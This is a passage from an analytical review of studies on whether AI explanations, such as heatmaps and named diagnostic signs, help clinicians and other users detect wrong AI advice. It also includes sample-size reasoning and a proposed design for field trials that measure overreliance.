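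Single experiments rarely measure Δ precisely. Suppose 400 people each make 20 decisions with advice from an AI that is right on 15 of them, and half the people also see explanations. Each group then makes only 1,000 decisions with wrong advice. If people follow about 75 per cent of the right advice and 40 per cent of the wrong, the margin of error for Δ is almost five percentage points either way, even before allowing for differences between people. Pooling ten such experiments with the same true effect would reduce it to about one and a half points.

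Researchers should publish these rates for each participant, or release the individual decisions, so that others can calculate how much people differ. Haag had to drop eight articles because nobody supplied the standard deviations. Researchers should also report whether the AI-only group saw a confidence score. Experiments that measure trust should have participants rate it after each piece of advice, so that a meta-analysis can compare how explanations affect trust in right and wrong advice.

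Much of the necessary data on behaviour may already exist. In a yes-or-no task, a person has followed the AI's advice if both are right or both are wrong. Without a new experiment, researchers who saved each decision and the accompanying advice can therefore calculate how often people followed correct advice and how often they followed incorrect advice. Haag's collection of studies would be a good place to start.

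## Evidence from professionals and systems in use

Many of the experiments described so far paid people a few cents to judge hotel reviews or solve mazes. A doctor who uses an AI system knows the subject, and following bad advice could harm a patient. Her expertise might make explanations more useful, because she can recognize a reason that makes no medical sense. But it might make little difference if she has no more practice at reading heatmaps than anyone else.

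### Biased advice about hospital patients

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a randomized study with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read written case descriptions (vignettes) of patients with acute respiratory failure, with each patient's symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

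Two vignettes had no AI advice, to measure how accurate the clinicians were alone. Six included a model's ratings. Three of these used a reasonably accurate model, and the other three used models that the researchers had trained to be biased. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the X-ray with each rating.

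Without advice, clinicians were right in 73.0 per cent of their assessments. The table shows how advice changed this, in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| | Advice only | Advice with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps should have been most useful with the biased models. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, that the team had deliberately made these explanations obvious. They showed the model focusing entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness. Clinicians who noticed this and ignored the model would have avoided the entire 11.3-point loss. The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2).

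That result shows that the heatmaps did not fully prevent the harm, but they could have recovered nearly two thirds of the loss or made it slightly worse. The paper's conclusion that they did not mitigate the harm is therefore a little too strong.

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith quote Jabbour's own account of the failure, which is that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. When the model used age, the heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density. To benefit from the heatmap, a clinician had to recognize that low bone density is a sign of age, infer that the model was using age, and then discount its rating. If the explanation had been a sentence saying that the model rated pneumonia as likely because the patient was over 80, the clinician would only have had to discount the rating.

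Fok and Weld's verification account does not fully explain the result. No heatmap could show whether the patient had pneumonia, but a clinician who rejected the advice and made her own diagnosis would have been back at about 73 per cent accuracy. Most participants therefore either did not notice the problem or could not ignore the rating. The Hospitalist reports that the loss came mainly from lower specificity, so clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

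The participants were younger than average for the profession and answered a web survey. They were the clinicians who decide on treatment, and radiologists might have understood the heatmaps better. The question still matters in practice because the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to let clinicians review a model's logic.

The results also show how much depends on how often advice is biased. If p is the share of cases with biased advice, then advice without heatmaps changes accuracy by

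2.9 × (1 − p) − 11.3 × p

percentage points, which becomes negative when p is above about 20 per cent. With heatmaps the threshold is about 33 per cent. Both thresholds are uncertain, and a hospital can't find out p from heatmaps. It has to compare the model's ratings with confirmed diagnoses.

### Explanations in a dermatologist's own terms

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the guesswork that heatmaps leave to the doctor. If the highlighted part of a skin lesion contains a real sign of cancer, a dermatologist will assume the model used it, even if the model was responding to a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same area.

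They tried to close the gap with a model that looks for established signs of melanoma, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It names the signs in words and outlines them on the image. The diagnosis depends on the named signs, so the words are more than a post-hoc explanation. The outlines come from Grad-CAM, which did badly at locating the right object in the tests with computer-generated scenes.

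The 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles in three phases: alone, with the model's diagnosis, and with both the diagnosis and its explanation. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles they diagnosed correctly, rose from 66.2 per cent alone to 72.3 per cent with the model's diagnosis. With explanations, it was 73.2 per cent, but this further increase was not significant.

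Clinicians' confidence and trust changed much more. Compared with advice alone, explanations raised their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12 per cent and their trust in the system's decisions by 18 per cent. The paper presents the increase in trust as encouraging, but its other figures suggest the trust was poorly calibrated. In the third phase, clinicians could see the model's confidence in each diagnosis, yet they trusted its high-confidence and low-confidence diagnoses almost equally (6.95 and 6.96 on average).

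Whether the system agreed with the clinicians mattered far more. Across both phases with advice, the average trust score was 7.55 when the clinician and the system gave the same diagnosis and 4.8 when they differed. A clinician who trusts a system because it agrees with her will also trust it when it makes the same mistake she does. Trust was also higher when the model cited the same signs as the clinician, as Chanda and colleagues expected, but the correlation was only 0.087.

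Explanations may have made clinicians slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong. With explanations, agreement with the system rose by 2.4 points overall, and agreement with its wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 points, from 63 to 67.9 per cent. Because the overall figure combines right and wrong diagnoses, agreement with right ones probably rose by less than 2.4 points. However, the 4.8-point rise could easily be chance, as its interval runs from −1.2 to 10.9.

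Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, got a better result with an improved version of the system. They asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each while a webcam or dedicated device tracked their eyes. Explanations raised balanced accuracy from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent, a statistically significant gain that amounts to less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist.

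The researchers suggest that the results differed from those of the 2024 study because the new model was more accurate, participants did not have to rate their trust and confidence, and the system displayed only its most confident explanation instead of all of them. The last reason is consistent with the apartment experiments, in which too much information seemed to distract people from obvious errors.

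The eye tracking shows that dermatologists looked more closely at cases where they disagreed with the model. With advice alone, their eyes rested on an average of 14.2 points when they agreed and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. But when the model was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the phases with and without explanations, so there is no sign that explanations made dermatologists examine its errors more closely.

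A weakness of both studies is that participants always saw advice alone first and then judged the same images again with explanations. The 2025 paper cites radiology research to argue that doctors rarely remember images they have seen before. But practice with the task and the software, or a change in how carefully people worked, could still have raised scores in the later phase. The researchers could have separated these effects from the effect of the explanations by showing half of the participants the explanations first.

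A third experiment used the same fixed order. The literature review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy alone, 87.7 per cent with AI advice and 88.5 per cent when heatmaps were added to the advice. The last increase was not significant. In all three experiments, accuracy was 0.8 to 2.8 percentage points higher after explanations were added. Practice alone might produce increases of that size, or the explanations might have a small real benefit like the one in Haag's meta-analysis.

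Doctors' ratings of an explanation are also a poor way to choose between designs. *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues, 2023) compared four classes of explanation in a clinical decision-support task. People found two of the classes easier to understand, but explanations could still lead them to rely too much on the system's recommendations.

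### Wrong advice and wrong reasons

Some clinical studies cannot detect overreliance. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the advice was correct, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. Agreeing with the system more often was therefore enough to raise accuracy.

Two other studies have designs that could reveal more. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the features and scores in a model's explanations of its insulin doses, then showed doctors these explanations without saying they had been altered. This resembles the shuffled group in the chemical-safety experiment. The doctors first chose a dose on their own, then chose again after seeing the model's dose, and again after also seeing the shuffled explanation. The study could therefore measure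 how a false explanation affected a decision already made with the model's advice.

However, experts first checked the shuffled explanations to make sure none matched a rare but plausible clinical situation. The faulty explanations were therefore implausible as well as false, and a doctor could reject them from medical knowledge alone. A better test would include false explanations that a specialist finds convincing.

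*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* studied decisions in a setting closer to real work, a simulated intensive care unit where unsafe advice could not harm patients. Physicians assessed six patients with sepsis, each represented by a mannequin and a set of records. A researcher playing the bedside nurse then asked them to prescribe fluids and a drug to raise blood pressure for the next hour. Some of the AI recommendations were safe and some were unsafe. When the researchers tested the cases on other doctors beforehand, 93 per cent of those doctors' judgements matched the intended safe or unsafe labels.

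Early trials of language models in hospitals often begin by asking staff for their opinions. *Improving Clinical Decision-Making in Treating Airway Diseases With an Expert System* describes a system built on Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions from documents that the user supplies. The system gave reasoning based on clinical guidelines. Three lung specialists rated its answers, and 67 per cent of their ratings were above average. Of the 20 emergency department staff who tried it, only three of whom were physicians, 16 expressed interest. These figures suggest that staff would be willing to use the system, but they do not show whether its reasoning would help them notice a wrong answer.

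### What practitioners use explanations for

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* notes that engineers usually want to understand a model's inner workings, for example to debug it, while clinicians care about whether its outputs are clinically relevant. It describes a model that predicted which intensive care patients would die in hospital. Closer inspection showed that a visit from a priest was one of the model's strong predictors.

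Families and staff often call a priest when a patient is dying, so a model can use priests' visits to predict death even though the visits don't cause it. The model could be accurate for as long as that habit lasted. If visiting patterns changed, it could misjudge patients' chances of survival, and staff might act too late or treat people unnecessarily. An engineer who finds out that the model uses the visits can see this problem without a causal model of intensive care.

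Moshkovitz and colleagues asked researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used explanations. The main results cover the 34 of 43 respondents who had used post-hoc methods. These were mostly academics, with only six from industry, so the survey provides little evidence about how companies work. Respondents could choose more than one goal. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to increase trust, and 18 to debug or improve a model. Only three mentioned complying with regulations.

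They often chose a method for convenience. Eighteen chose one because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and 10 because rigorous research supported it. The most common type was feature attributions, which 24 people used.

Their ways of checking explanations were often weak. Fifteen compared the explanations with expert knowledge, which mainly tests plausibility. Thirteen ran sanity checks, 12 used a quantitative measure, and only four ran a study with users. Eight either did not check faithfulness or assumed it.

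Fifteen people didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and just as many struggled to explain the results to end users. Yet 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. This fits poorly with the paper's claim that people often generate explanations and then discard them. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that satisfied users may have been more willing to answer. They also cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, which found that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations while misunderstanding and misusing them.

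The nine respondents who used only interpretable models were more positive. All said the models had helped significantly or moderately, and six had chosen their method because rigorous research supported it. They also did not have to check whether a separate explanation matched the model. Nine people are too few for a firm comparison, and they may have had problems that a simple model could solve.

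*Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) also surveyed 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, after they had spent about 15 minutes trying an AI tool for writing systematic literature reviews. The tool requires users to approve its output at several points. Asked how far they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking, 22 people gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5, and 19 gave a 1 or 2.

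This is a good reason not to treat an approval button as proof that somebody has checked the text. But it isn't evidence of overreliance, because the researchers did not measure how accurate the summaries were or whether people checked them. They also did not compare versions of the tool with and without explanations. In open comments, several participants asked for clearer links between the generated text and its source papers. Such links would be sensible to test, since links helped people with factual questions in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

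### What vignettes and surveys leave out

A vignette lets researchers show many clinicians the same patient and the same mistake, which is almost impossible on a ward. But it removes most of what makes the decision difficult in practice. The clinician can't order another test, return to the patient an hour later or ask a colleague who knows the family, and she isn't looking after ten other people. On a ward, real stakes might make her more careful and time pressure might make her check less, but a vignette can't show which effect is stronger.

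AI errors are also far too common in these studies to reflect normal use. Half of the AI advice in Jabbour and colleagues' vignettes came from a biased model. Someone who sees a wrong recommendation once a month may stop looking for errors, or may gradually learn which patients the system gets wrong. A session with six pieces of advice is too short for either to happen.

The mix of patients also affects whether an explanation helps. In the 2025 melanoma study, half of the lesions in each set were cancers, whereas most of those that dermatologists see are clearly benign. An explanation that makes doctors a little more suspicious would help them catch more melanomas in the study, but in a clinic it might mostly lead to unnecessary surgery. The 2025 paper acknowledges this difference and notes that dermatologists normally have other information about the patient. It calls for prospective studies,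 which follow new patients as they receive care.

Research on real patients doesn't always show how clinicians use an AI system's advice. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* collected cases from several German centres and compared an AI system's accuracy with that of dermatologists. It did not examine explanations or how the system affected dermatologists' treatment decisions, so a hospital could not learn from it how its own doctors would act on the advice.

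Surveys can show what people want from explanations and which methods they choose, and they sometimes reveal problems that no experimenter thought of. But people can't report an error they never noticed. The clinicians who followed biased advice in Jabbour and colleagues' study presumably thought their diagnoses were reasonable.

### Trials that record errors

Field trials would have to measure decisions and outcomes while people do their normal work. The field experiment with employment counsellors did this, and found that some explanations made decisions worse. In medicine, a trial could begin with every clinic using AI support without explanations. Each month, a few clinics chosen at random would add explanations, until all had them. Researchers could then compare clinics with and without explanations in the same month. This would separate the effect of explanations from the effect of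 practice, which the melanoma studies could not do.

For each patient, the trial would record the model's advice and stated confidence, the doctor's decision, and the diagnosis confirmed by later tests. The confirmed diagnosis is the hardest to obtain. Suppose 1,000 lesions include 50 melanomas, and the model misclassifies five of them as harmless. If doctors accept its advice on four of the five, nobody takes a biopsy of those four, and the records will show agreement and no errors. Researchers would have to follow up at least a random sample of the patients who were sent home to avoid mistaking the most dangerous kind of overreliance for good performance.

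The trial would also have to be large, because good systems make few errors. Suppose doctors follow 65 per cent of wrong advice, and a better explanation would reduce this to 55 per cent. Researchers would need about 370 pieces of wrong advice in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That means about 3,700 patients per group if the model is right 90 per cent of the time, and about 18,500 if it is right 98 per cent. The real numbers would be higher, since the same doctor tends to make similar decisions. Hospitals that already store the model's advice next to the doctor's decision could supply much of the data cheaply.

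No ethics committee would let researchers give doctors deliberately biased advice about real patients, so researchers have to study the rarest and most dangerous errors in simulations like the intensive care unit with mannequins. They could also observe the same doctors in the clinic. If the doctors who catch more errors in the simulation also catch more in the clinic, researchers could use simulations with more confidence to test new explanations before they reach patients.

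Another group of clinics should receive a short record of how the model has performed on similar patients, rather than explanations. This would fairly test Afroogh and colleagues' proposal to verify predictions instead of explaining them. For the model that used age, the record might show that the model had overestimated pneumonia in most patients over 80. A doctor could act on that without interpreting a picture of the patient's ribs.

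The trial should count missed illnesses and unnecessary treatments separately, since an explanation could reduce one and increase the other. It should also measure how long decisions take. Questionnaires about trust and satisfaction are easy enough to include, and comparing the answers with the recorded errors would show whether the doctors who like an explanation most are also the ones who catch the model's mistakes.
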